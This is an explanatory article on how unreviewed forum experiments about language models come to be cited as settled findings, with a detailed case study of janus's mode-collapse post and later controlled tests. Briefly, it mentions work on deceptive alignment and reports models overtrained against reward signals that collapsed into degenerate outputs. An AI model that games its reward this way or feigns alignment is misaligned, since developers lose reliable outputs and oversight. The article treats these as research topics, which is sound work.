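# Unreviewed Forum Experiments Cited as Established Findings in Machine Learning Papers

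## How a forum experiment becomes a cited finding

AI safety researchers often publish experiments first as posts on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Machine learning papers then cite those posts, and can leave out their caveats. One example concerns mode collapse, the tendency of a tuned model to give much the same answer again and again. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) called it "pretty well-understood" in models tuned by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and cited the pseudonymous writer janus, whose 2022 post on the subject is titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*.

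A forum result is an empirical claim first published in a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, without formal peer review. This includes experiments that researchers posted first and wrote up for a conference a year later, because the claim was circulating before any referee saw it, but excludes posts that summarise already published papers. In many such posts, the author acknowledges having run only one model on a few prompts.

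### What the two sites check

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. The team that runs LessWrong also runs the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018 for research on making powerful AI systems safe. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

A moderator reads a newcomer's first post before it goes live, according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, and the team lists its rejections publicly, usually with a reason. LessWrong's guide for new users lists what moderators look for: a clear introduction, a grasp of the site's basic ideas about reasoning, awareness of earlier discussion, writing addressed to the site's readers, and a higher standard if the subject is AI. The guide doesn't require anyone to rerun an experiment, read the code or judge whether twenty prompts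 are enough. Established authors' posts go live at once. Moderators look at every new post to sort it into spam, personal blog or front page, and a front-page post has to be relevant, unlikely to become dated, and an attempt to explain rather than persuade.

The Alignment Forum vets people more strictly than it vets experiments. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a set of questions and answers from 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts to the site. An administrator, replying in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, said that the team turns down almost all applications and prefers to invite people. Everyone else's submissions wait up to three days for a decision. According to the AI Alignment Forum's notice to non-members, the text is already on LessWrong during that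 time and stays there whatever the decision. A post that the Alignment Forum rejects can therefore still be read and cited.

Quality control comes mostly from readers, after a post is published. The founders of the Alignment Forum describe this distributed rating of posts as "peer review", in their own quotation marks. But the LessWrong FAQ asks people to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this", and votes count for more when they come from users who have received many upvotes. Readers can register agreement separately on comments, but not on posts. A citing author can therefore infer from a score of 200 that established users were glad to have the post, but not that anyone checked the result. The same is largely true of curation, in which moderators pick about three posts a week that they find especially well written, insightful or important.

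Comments, if a forum post gets any, are the closest thing it has to a referee's report, but they come from volunteers after publication, and the author need not answer them. Authors can also edit a post at any time. After learning that OpenAI had not trained the model discussed in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) in the way the post assumed, janus changed the title, put a correction at the top and left the body alone, then wrote *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* so that more people would see the news. In the copy hosted by Conjecture, janus's employer at the time, janus admits to not remembering how the assumption came to go unquestioned. Readers who open the link now see the correction first, but those who find the claim in a paper's introduction see it in whatever wording that paper uses.

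The two sites and their neighbour, the Effective Altruism Forum, also have a custom called the "epistemic status". *Epistemic status*, an explainer on that forum, borrows Urban Dictionary's definition of it as a short disclaimer at the top of a post about "how confident the author is in the contents of the post", what tests the claim has passed, and how much reputation the author would stake on it. Users disagree about whether the note should give a degree of confidence or the grounds for it. The note is voluntary, and because it sits at the top of the page, a person who copies one sentence from the middle will not pick it up.

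None of this is review before publication. *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement cross-posted to LessWrong, introduces a planned peer-reviewed journal for the field whose organisers want to provide that review, though how much it would catch is a separate question.

### Ideas, methods and findings

Papers cite forum posts for several kinds of content, including ideas and methods. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, for example, takes from Evan Hubinger's post "How likely is deceptive alignment?" the idea of distinguishing three ways a model could come to look well behaved in training. Readers can judge an idea by thinking about it, so it matters little whether a journal or a forum published it first. Other people can try a method themselves, and they will usually notice if it fails.

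An empirical finding is a statement that a model behaves in a certain way under certain conditions. The reader depends on an experiment that somebody else ran, and the conditions are part of the finding. Removing them leaves a broader claim that nobody has tested.

A paper that cites a forum post for its method can also adopt the post's findings. For example, a pseudonymous author introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post as a technique for reading off what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. The post also used the technique to draw a finding, that models guess early and then refine the guess.

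### How citation alone creates authority

Medicine has a well-documented case of a conjecture coming to be treated as fact through citation. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one claim through the literature on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg searched PubMed for relevant English-language papers and found that 242 of the 766 results discussed the molecules concerned. From these he extracted every statement of the claim and every reference supporting it, 675 citations in all. He sorted the papers by whether they contained original data and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

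There were 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones. He also counted paths, which are chains of citations that lead from one paper to another, and found 220,553 that supported the claim and 28 that were critical of it.

The underlying experiments were much less one-sided. Four papers with original data, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, while six others weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in biopsy sections that typically contain thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, a pattern Greenberg calls citation bias. Nobody published a rebuttal of the conflicting results, and later papers rarely cited them.

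Another distortion is amplification, in which a claim gains apparent support from papers that have no data of their own on the question. Of all the citation paths, 95% passed through four review articles by one research group. Citing such a review adds no evidence, but the next author sees one more paper that agrees with the claim.

Greenberg's third family, invention, bears most directly on forum results. It has several members:

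- Citation transmutation turns a hypothesis into a fact by citation alone. One paper had proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come before the other damage. No experiment in between had settled the order.
- Citation diversion keeps the reference and changes its meaning. A study had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two; three later papers cited it as confirmation. Over ten years those three citations fed 7,848 supportive paths.
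- A dead end citation leads to a paper with nothing on the point at all. Of 37 citations for the claim that β amyloid accumulates early, nine were of this sort.
- Back door invention passes off conference abstracts as full, peer-reviewed papers. Greenberg counted 17 such citations, in seven papers.
- Title invention announces experimental results in the title of a paper that reports no such experiment.

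He explains the pattern partly as an information cascade, in which people find it advantageous to follow the prevailing view instead of relying on private information. Many authors may never have heard of the contrary data, because no review article mentioned it. He also obtained nine funded grant proposals through a freedom of information request and found citation bias or invention in eight.

Greenberg studied one claim about one disease and did no experiments to test whether the claim was true. Sorting citations into supportive and critical also takes judgement, and a second investigator checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. The study therefore gives no rate for science at large, but similar citation habits have been reported elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applied the same kind of analysis to surgeons' follow-up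 studies of an operation for cancer that has spread to the lungs. It reports that believers in the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned whether the operation works received two citations.

Forum results spread through smaller citation networks, often from a single post, so counting paths would be less informative. The mechanism requires only a citation chain, a sequence of papers in which later authors repeat an earlier claim, whether or not they have read the original. Transmutation and diversion can happen at the first link. The comparison with the back door is looser, because an author who lists a LessWrong post under its own name misrepresents nothing. Still, the reader of the main text sees a surname and a year, as for a journal article.

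### Three grades of citation

The wording of later citations makes a forum experiment look like an established finding, so it helps to grade that wording. In a hypothetical example, a researcher named Brandt posts an experiment on a forum in 2023. Brandt gave one small model twenty questions with spelling mistakes, found that its answers were shorter than its answers to the same questions spelled correctly, and called the result preliminary. Later papers could cite this in three ways.

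A scoped citation includes the setting of the result or its preliminary status: "In a preliminary test with twenty questions, Brandt (2023) found that one small model answered more briefly when the question contained spelling mistakes."

An attributed citation names the finder and drops the rest: "Brandt (2023) found that spelling mistakes make language models answer more briefly."

An unqualified citation states the claim as a general fact and gives the source only in brackets: "Language models answer more briefly when a question contains spelling mistakes (Brandt, 2023)."

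The attributed version is already much broader than the experiment, since it refers to "language models" when the experiment tested only one. But readers can still see that the claim comes from someone in particular, who might have been wrong. The unqualified version lacks that warning, and it is the easiest of the three for the next author to copy.

The grade describes only the sentence, and Brandt may still turn out to be right about all models. Many unqualified citations rest on solid work. For example, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states without qualification that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less diverse, and cites four research papers for it. An unqualified citation becomes a problem when the only source cited is a result that its own author would have hedged.

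### The technical terms

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program generates text by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. The formula is H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x), summed over all possible tokens x. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it falls to about 0.33, and if the model is certain of the next token, it is zero. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a later forum post, defines mode collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in entropy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from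 Human Feedback* uses the same term for a loss of diversity among whole samples of text. The two often occur together, but they are different measurements, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

If P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the first token contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), about −0.29, and the second contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.80. Their sum, KL(P‖Q), is about 0.51 nats. Two identical distributions give zero. The order matters, since KL(Q‖P) for the same pair is about 0.37.

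A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 entries. Experimenters can overwrite an activation, let the model finish its computation, and use KL divergence to measure how much its predictions have changed. Whether that change is large depends on the baseline it is compared with. A KL divergence of 0.5 nats is large if a random change of the same size to the activation produces 0.05 nats, but unremarkable if the random change produces 0.6.

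A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions. Researchers hope each direction will stand for something a person can name. An encoder turns an activation A into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions, weighted by these coefficients. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) writes the result as SAE(A) = decode(encode(A)). SAE(A) never matches A exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error.

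In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), the experimenters pushed GPT-2's activations along the direction of the reconstruction error by varying amounts and plotted the KL divergence of the predictions. The curve typically stayed nearly flat at first and then climbed. They note that the flat stretch agrees with an observation Heimersheim and Mendel had reported in a forum post. This attributed citation is fairly harmless because the new measurements appear beside it.

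A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further to imitate chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the language model then trains to score well on that reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for diverging from the base model, so the language model is trained to maximise the reward minus β × KL(tuned model‖base model), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF can both start from the same base model and the same human ratings, and a user who sees only the finished product may be unable to tell which method produced it.

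### The choice of cases

The cases are six forum results: mode collapse after human-feedback training, the claim that SAE errors are pathological, the logit lens, inverse scaling (tasks on which larger models did worse), Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, and glitch tokens (strings that make a model behave strangely). Each claim can be traced to a particular post, is cited in research papers, and was later tested. Glitch tokens are included partly because that discovery held up well, and a set of only failures would show little about forum results in general.

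The conditions still skew the sample, because researchers tend to test claims that have already attracted attention. A forum result that three papers repeated and nobody re-examined would not qualify, however wrong it was. It also appears that nobody has systematically audited how often papers hedge when they cite forum posts, so the sentences quoted from citing papers are examples and can't be used to estimate how common each grade is.

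## Mode collapse blamed on human-feedback training

On 8 November 2022, janus, then working at the AI company Conjecture, published a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". The post described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI hadn't used on that model. Researchers have since found that RLHF can make a model's output less varied, so the claim others took from the post is roughly right, although janus's experiments could not have shown it.

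### One model and a few prompts

janus called *Mysteries of mode collapse* an "infodump" of observations, and moved the hypotheses and proposed experiments to a separate draft. The first observation came from asking text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" several times. The model replied each time, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. An older OpenAI base model, davinci, gave replies that differed widely. "Are AIs real?" drew almost the same template from text-davinci-002.

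At first janus suspected that the model had memorised a polite way to handle controversial questions. That explanation seemed too simple after a second prompt, the opening of a greentext (a kind of very short story from the message board 4chan) about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. In sample after sample, the narrator left the scene just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's tuning data probably contained few such stories, so janus inferred that the narrowing of outputs had spread to prompts unlike those in training.

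The random-number test is the best known. janus asked each model for a random integer between 0 and 100 and measured the probability of every possible answer. The probabilities were fairly even for davinci, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a pronounced peak at 97. People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model that accurately imitates them might favour some numbers too. janus therefore also tried prompts in which a speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002's answers still looked biased. Across the prompt variants, its top answer usually had a probability between 10% and 70%.

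Entropy puts a number on this. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits, and a uniform choice among 100 numbers carries log₂(100), about 6.64 bits. Suppose instead that 97 has a probability of 0.7 and the other 99 numbers share the remaining 0.3 equally:

H = 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(99/0.3) ≈ 0.36 + 2.51 = 2.87 bits

That is less than half the entropy of a uniform distribution. But if 97 has a probability of only 0.1 and the other numbers share the rest equally, the entropy is about 6.44 bits, even though 97 comes up ten times as often as it should. So whether a model looks collapsed on this measure depends a good deal on the prompt.

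Some people suggested to janus that the tuning had merely lowered the model's effective temperature. Temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before a token is drawn by making each probability p proportional to p^(1/T). T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, lower values sharpen it, and higher values flatten it. If tuning worked like a lower temperature, raising the setting should undo it. janus tried this on the question about bugs. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they stayed close to the usual template at first but soon turned into nonsense. This is unsurprising, because a token that is 990 times as likely as a sensible rival at T = 1 is still about 38 times as likely at T = 1.9, where thousands of nonsensical tokens have also gained probability.

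janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0, where it always takes the likeliest token. After most edits the reply drifted back to the same ending. In one case, janus inserted a remark that believers in bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", and the last sentence still came out word for word as before. janus called such endings attractors, and reported finding none in the base model.

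The temperature test used one question at two settings, and the attractor demonstration used a handful of edits to replies to that same question. The greentext result came from a single story. Only the random-number result drew on a wider set of prompts, which janus documented separately. The main worry is that janus chose the prompts because they looked strange and ran them all on one tuned model. Sampling noise is less of a concern, since OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities themselves. In the post, janus also reported that some prompts got varied answers from text-davinci-002, and that its random numbers were more even than davinci's when it was prompted to imitate a Python interpreter.

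### The wrong training method

janus then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI later published a description of its models that settled the matter. It had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given the top mark of 7 out of 7. People's judgements did shape the model, then, but only by selecting the examples it imitated. No reward model scored its own attempts during training, and that step is what defines RLHF.

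The mistake, as janus describes it, resembles the information cascades that Greenberg described in medicine. For months janus had talked to dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF" and nobody objected. Some of them seemed likely to know how OpenAI trained its models, and janus thinks their silence may have seemed like confirmation. The same assumption was common on Twitter and in other posts. Reinforcement learning also has a reputation for reducing entropy, so each new example of repetition made the assumed cause look more certain. The acknowledgements in the forum copy of *Mysteries of mode collapse* thank people at Conjecture, Anthropic and OpenAI for discussions, which evidently hadn't exposed the error before publication.

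Some of this information had been public all along. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note in a blog post that the versions it had released used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method. janus found the note only while writing the correction.

In the note at the top of the retitled post, janus asks readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the unchanged body says OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. This is a simple correction and a fair one for people who read from the beginning, but someone who follows a link to the random numbers will still find janus asking why RLHF made the model so biased.

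janus continued to believe that RLHF could produce the same behaviour, on the strength of two examples from other people. In one, OpenAI researchers had deliberately trained a summarising model too hard against a reward model, and it began to put every summary into the same misspelt template. The other was an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. He recalled a model that his team had accidentally overtrained to produce text with positive sentiment, and which steered every story towards a wedding party. Both cases do involve reinforcement learning. But both models had gone well past the point at which a developer would stop, and the second learned from a sentiment score instead of people's preferences between answers. They show what reinforcement learning can do at an extreme, which leaves open what it does in a finished product.

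### A test on a model that did have RLHF

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 at the end of November 2022, after janus's correction, and this time had trained the model with RLHF. That made a direct check possible. In early 2023, another researcher at Conjecture ran some of janus's prompts on the new model and published the results as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*.

The tester failed to reproduce the peak at 97. On two of janus's random-number prompts and two new ones, which imitated a Python session and a command line, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. Supervised fine-tuning did seem to have narrowed text-davinci-002's range of answers on janus's two prompts. The greentext result appeared even in davinci, which had received no such tuning. Of ten completions, six had the narrator leaving, three became repetitive and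 one did neither.

This test was no larger than the one it checked. It used a handful of random-number prompts, and the entropies had wide error bars because OpenAI's interface did not return a probability for every token. The tester sampled the ten greentext completions at a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most likely ending and so makes any model look more repetitive. The first version also wrongly treated davinci as the base model for both tuned models, and commenters pointed out that OpenAI had built them on code-davinci-002. In a footnote to the post being checked, janus had already said this was probably so. The tester reran the comparison, and an early result, in which the base model had the lowest entropy, came out weaker than hoped.

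The tester also gave a theoretical argument. RLHF normally includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, and two distributions with a small KL divergence between them can't differ much in entropy. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so it might be expected to narrow a model's outputs more. The tester admitted that they had worked out the bound quickly and that its constants might be too loose to matter in practice.

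Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, raised a different objection. Gwern had spent hours generating Japanese-style verse and found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous than text-davinci-002, which would be odd if RLHF did not reduce variety. Gwern suggested that janus might be right about the phenomenon for the wrong reasons, and that entropy per token was the wrong measure. In Christiano's anecdote, every story had the same plot, leading to a wedding, but the model may have had plenty of choice about each word along the way. Its entropy per token could then be as high as any other model's. Gwern proposed measuring entropy over longer stretches of text, or comparing whole samples by their meaning. The tester replied that this had been tried with OpenAI's tool for turning texts into vectors, which put similar completions far apart.

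Gwern's verses were also an anecdote, but the point about measurement is sound. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether RLHF makes whole texts more alike, though it does undermine janus's specific examples as evidence about RLHF. The tester ended up close to that position. After OpenAI reported that RLHF had made GPT-4's stated probabilities match its accuracy less well, the tester added this result to the post as an example of RLHF lowering entropy, and kept only the claim that nobody had a strong argument for blaming RLHF more than fine-tuning. The tester also noted that people had kept assuming a connection in several other forum posts.

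### What papers cited for the claim

*Conditioning Predictive Models* called mode collapse "pretty well-understood" in February 2023, some months after the correction. Its reference for this, labelled Jan22a, matches janus's post in author, year and subject. The only qualification is the word "often". Janus thanks Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, in the post, so he probably knew the source of the claim.

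The paper also gives a conceptual reason that does not depend on text-davinci-002. If a person rates a model's statements by how plausible it is that a human would make them, the model can score well by making only plausible statements, even if it leaves some plausible ones out. This argument gives the claim some support, but the paper's only evidence that the effect occurs in practice was the reference, which described an experiment on a model trained without RLHF.

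Better evidence was available at the time. Khalifa and colleagues in 2021 and Perez and colleagues in 2022 had measured a loss of diversity after reinforcement learning by scoring how much word sequences overlap between samples. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in July 2023, cites these two and two others where it makes the same claim. It does not rest the claim on janus's post, although its co-author Tomasz Korbak evidently knew of the post, which thanks him as Tomek in its acknowledgements.

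The most careful citations are in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, which appeared in October 2023 and then at ICLR 2024. The paper cites janus once for "some speculation" about how the steps of RLHF affect diversity, and again for mode collapse as something "hypothesised to occur under RLHF fine-tuning". Both count as scoped citations because they present the matter as unsettled, though neither mentions that janus's model had not been trained with RLHF.

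Even so, the second citation shifts the meaning slightly. Kirk and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a model drifting towards the same style across different inputs. janus's experiments mostly concerned the same input, or slight variations on it. The post notes that dissimilar prompts led text-davinci-002 to different attractors, and that the wedding party in Christiano's anecdote was unusual because every story led to it. The hypothesis that Kirk and colleagues tested therefore owes more to that anecdote than to anything janus measured.

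In February, Hamilton (2024) wrote in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* that, to the best of the author's knowledge, nobody had yet reported in the literature that large language models can suffer from mode collapse. The forum post doesn't count if "the literature" means formal publications, but three papers from 2023 had already discussed mode collapse by name.

Hamilton's study had three OpenAI models write 1,458 stories each, one for every combination of requested author, audience and genre. A program looked for recurring topics. Stories from gpt-3.5-turbo, the newest of the three, repeated the same themes and names, such as Amara and Rachel, regardless of the requested author. The program found no coherent topic in most stories from the two older models. One of these, text-davinci-003, had been through RLHF, and the other had only supervised tuning. The visible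 jump in repetition was therefore between two models that both had RLHF. Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training was the cause and asked others to confirm the result.

Other papers treated the phenomenon as common knowledge. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, call the lower diversity of instruction-tuned models "a well-known anecdotal observation", which accurately describes what janus had contributed. A longer version of the abstract, which EleutherAI lists as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, gives the example that ChatGPT seems to know only a handful of jokes. O'Mahony and colleagues measured each stage of tuning and found that the supervised and reward-based stages affected different kinds of diversity, namely the spread of next-token predictions and the variety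 of finished outputs.

Four later papers state the claim, or something near it, on the authority of other sources:

- *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), from June, attributes "attractor states" in tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2 to mode collapse, which it describes as a common problem in reinforcement learning that also plagues RLHF.
- *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), from January, states that many works have shown RLHF to reduce diversity substantially "along several linguistic axes", and cites Kirk and colleagues among others.
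- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also from January, reports that collapse has become increasingly apparent in RLHF, and cites Kirk and colleagues for the loss of diversity.
- *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), from May, dates the first observations of mode collapse in language models to the arrival of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and cites Hamilton and two papers from 2022 that describe how companies trained such models.

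The first of these uses the words "attractor" and "mode collapse," as janus did, but neither word proves that it drew on janus. Mode collapse was already a familiar fault of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, and janus borrowed the term from work on them. Its meaning has continued to broaden. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* links mode collapse to fears about training on synthetic data and cites work by Shumailov and colleagues. *Diverse Preference Optimization* cites the same work under the name "model collapse," which is a different process in which models degrade as they train on the output of earlier models.

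These later references are mostly better than the post because they lead to measurements, but they can lose the scope of a result in the same way. For example, the statement that RLHF reduces diversity, with a citation to Kirk and colleagues, omits that they found this in one of the two tasks they tried.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For the first, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on summaries written by people. They then trained a copy of the fine-tuned model with RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. They also tested best-of-N, in which they sampled 16 summaries for each post from the fine-tuned model and used the reward model to select the best. Best-of-N uses the same learned preferences as RLHF but no reinforcement learning.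 The three conditions therefore separate the two methods that janus had confused.

They gave each model 500 posts and drew 16 summaries of each. Per-input diversity is the average variety among the 16 summaries of one post. Across-input diversity is the variety among the first summaries of all the posts. They scored variety in three ways: counting distinct word sequences, turning texts into vectors and measuring their similarity, and using another model to check how often pairs of sentences contradict or imply each other.

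On the first two scores, summaries of the same post were much less varied after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. Summaries of different posts became only slightly less varied. Best-of-N summaries varied across posts about as much as the fine-tuned model's, or more, which suggests that the drop comes partly from the reinforcement learning and not just from the preferences. Kirk and colleagues call the drop across posts the first rigorous demonstration of mode collapse across inputs arising from RLHF. They saw the same trends in five sizes of another base model, OPT.

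The third score showed no meaningful difference, so the summaries were about equally varied in what they logically claimed. The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference on any score in initial tests. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures suit short texts and that the longer outputs of RLHF models made the comparison less clear. The baseline may also have lacked variety already, because the supervised model in that task had learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, which was itself trained with RLHF.

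Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the penalty for departing from the starting model protects variety. In their experiments, a larger penalty weight β lowered the reward, as expected, but it also lowered per-input diversity. In theory, the penalty should protect variety. Suppose the starting model gives two replies equally often, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. A model that only maximises expected reward will always give the first. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. At β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the first reply becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, and a larger β would bring the ratio closer to even. The experimental result counts against the argument that came with the test on text-davinci-003, at least in this setting.

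The broad claim therefore holds up well for the summarising task. But the comparison is only between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. It does not show how much variety the fine-tuning had already removed from the base model, which is the question janus's observations raise.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) addresses that question using Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The study tests 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that include summaries, mathematics, code and stories.

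Two of the lineages, Think and Instruct, both go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Think starts with about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models, while the Instruct data come from a wider range of sources. A third lineage, RL-Zero, applies RL directly to the base model.

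Karouzos and colleagues turned the outputs into vectors and measured the distances between them. The changes below are averages over the 15 tasks, given as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards, and regained a little during reinforcement learning. The Instruct model lost less in supervised fine-tuning and a good deal more in the preference stage. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both the training data and the method shape where a model loses diversity. They recommend drawing training examples from many models instead of one or two.

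The paper's evidence supports a slightly weaker version of this claim. The researchers didn't train the models themselves, so the data were not the only thing that varied. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already fine-tuned Think model, so its −38 is a partial recovery from −62, and retraining could have contributed to that recovery along with broader data. The two lineages also finish at nearly the same level, and the paper notes that data seem to affect when and how sharply diversity falls more than how far it falls.

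This also isn't a test of RLHF in the strict sense, because the rewards in the last stage came from checkable answers and the developers had dropped the penalty for departing from the starting model. The 93% for RL-Zero does show that reinforcement learning needn't cause collapse by itself. But RL-Zero was a much worse product, solving between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

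Part of the loss of diversity was also desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. On tasks with checkable answers, the share of the loss that remained when only correct answers were counted ranged from under 10% on one coding test to 83% on a test of following instructions.

These results support Gwern's point about measurement. On story writing, the Think lineage's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 with tuning, while its score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more alike even though their wording became more varied. A researcher who measured only the wording would have concluded that tuning had made the model more creative.

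"Collapse" may also be too strong. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), an October study of about 1.1 million poems by 16 models with downloadable weights, found that models that usually repeat themselves can still produce novel poems, especially when given rare or unusual prompts. It proposes calling the problem laziness. janus had noticed something similar in 2022: reasonable alternatives to text-davinci-002's most likely words were still in its predictions, with probabilities near zero. The Olmo 3 results are compatible with this because they used 16 samples per prompt. If a model gives an unusual answer once in a thousand attempts, 16 samples will miss it about 98% of the time.

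### Right claim, wrong evidence

Controlled evidence now supports the claim that RLHF can reduce diversity, at least for summaries. But janus's experiments still don't support it, because they would have produced the same results if RLHF had no effect on diversity.

The post looks better once the cause it gave is corrected. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated outputs that came largely from its earlier models, and the resulting model gave strikingly uniform answers. The Think lineage of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in much the same way, by imitating the outputs of a few other models. janus may well have seen an early case of that effect. RLHF could also have been involved indirectly, since some of the models that supplied the outputs may have been trained with it, and fine-tuning would then have copied their behavior. The tester at Conjecture doubted this because text-davinci-003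 showed no collapse on the prompts tried, but that model came later and can't have supplied any of the data. OpenAI has not said enough about the models that did supply it to settle whether RLHF played a part.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that mode collapse might be useful for safety, because a model that says only what a human would probably say is easier to use for predicting humans, and counts this in favour of RLHF. If fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples has the same effect, this is a much weaker argument for RLHF. A developer who wants more variety could also replace RLHF but keep the narrow examples that caused most of the collapse.

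In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern now says the loss of diversity follows "RLHF or instruction-tuning", which allows for both causes. A citation in February 2023 could also have been limited to what janus (2022) found: on a few prompts, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated examples, gave much less varied answers than an older base model.

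## The claim that sparse autoencoder errors are pathological

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported in the forum post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024) that errors from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do far more damage to a language model than random errors of the same size. Other researchers have reproduced the main measurement, so this result is better supported than janus's post. However, its conclusion depends on the comparison with random errors, which Gurnee doubted from the start. By that autumn, two researchers had found that the damage looked fairly ordinary compared with that from a more realistic kind of random error.

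### Equal distances, unequal damage

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation x, written SAE(x), misses x by some distance e. Training penalises the SAE for that distance and for the total size of its coefficients. But researchers want a reconstruction that the rest of the model can use just as it would use the original, and a short distance doesn't guarantee that. Gurnee tested how well distance stands in for that goal:

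1. Replace x with SAE(x) at one layer and measure the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.
2. Replace x instead with x + e·u, where u is a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction. This point is exactly as far from x as SAE(x) is.
3. Measure the KL divergence again and compare the two.

He also compared how much the loss rose. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

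Joseph Bloom had trained the SAEs on GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE had 24,576 directions, 32 times the number of entries in the activation. Gurnee used 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. At every layer, the SAE reconstruction produced a higher average KL divergence than the random point did, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.5, and a larger average rise in loss, by a factor of two to four.

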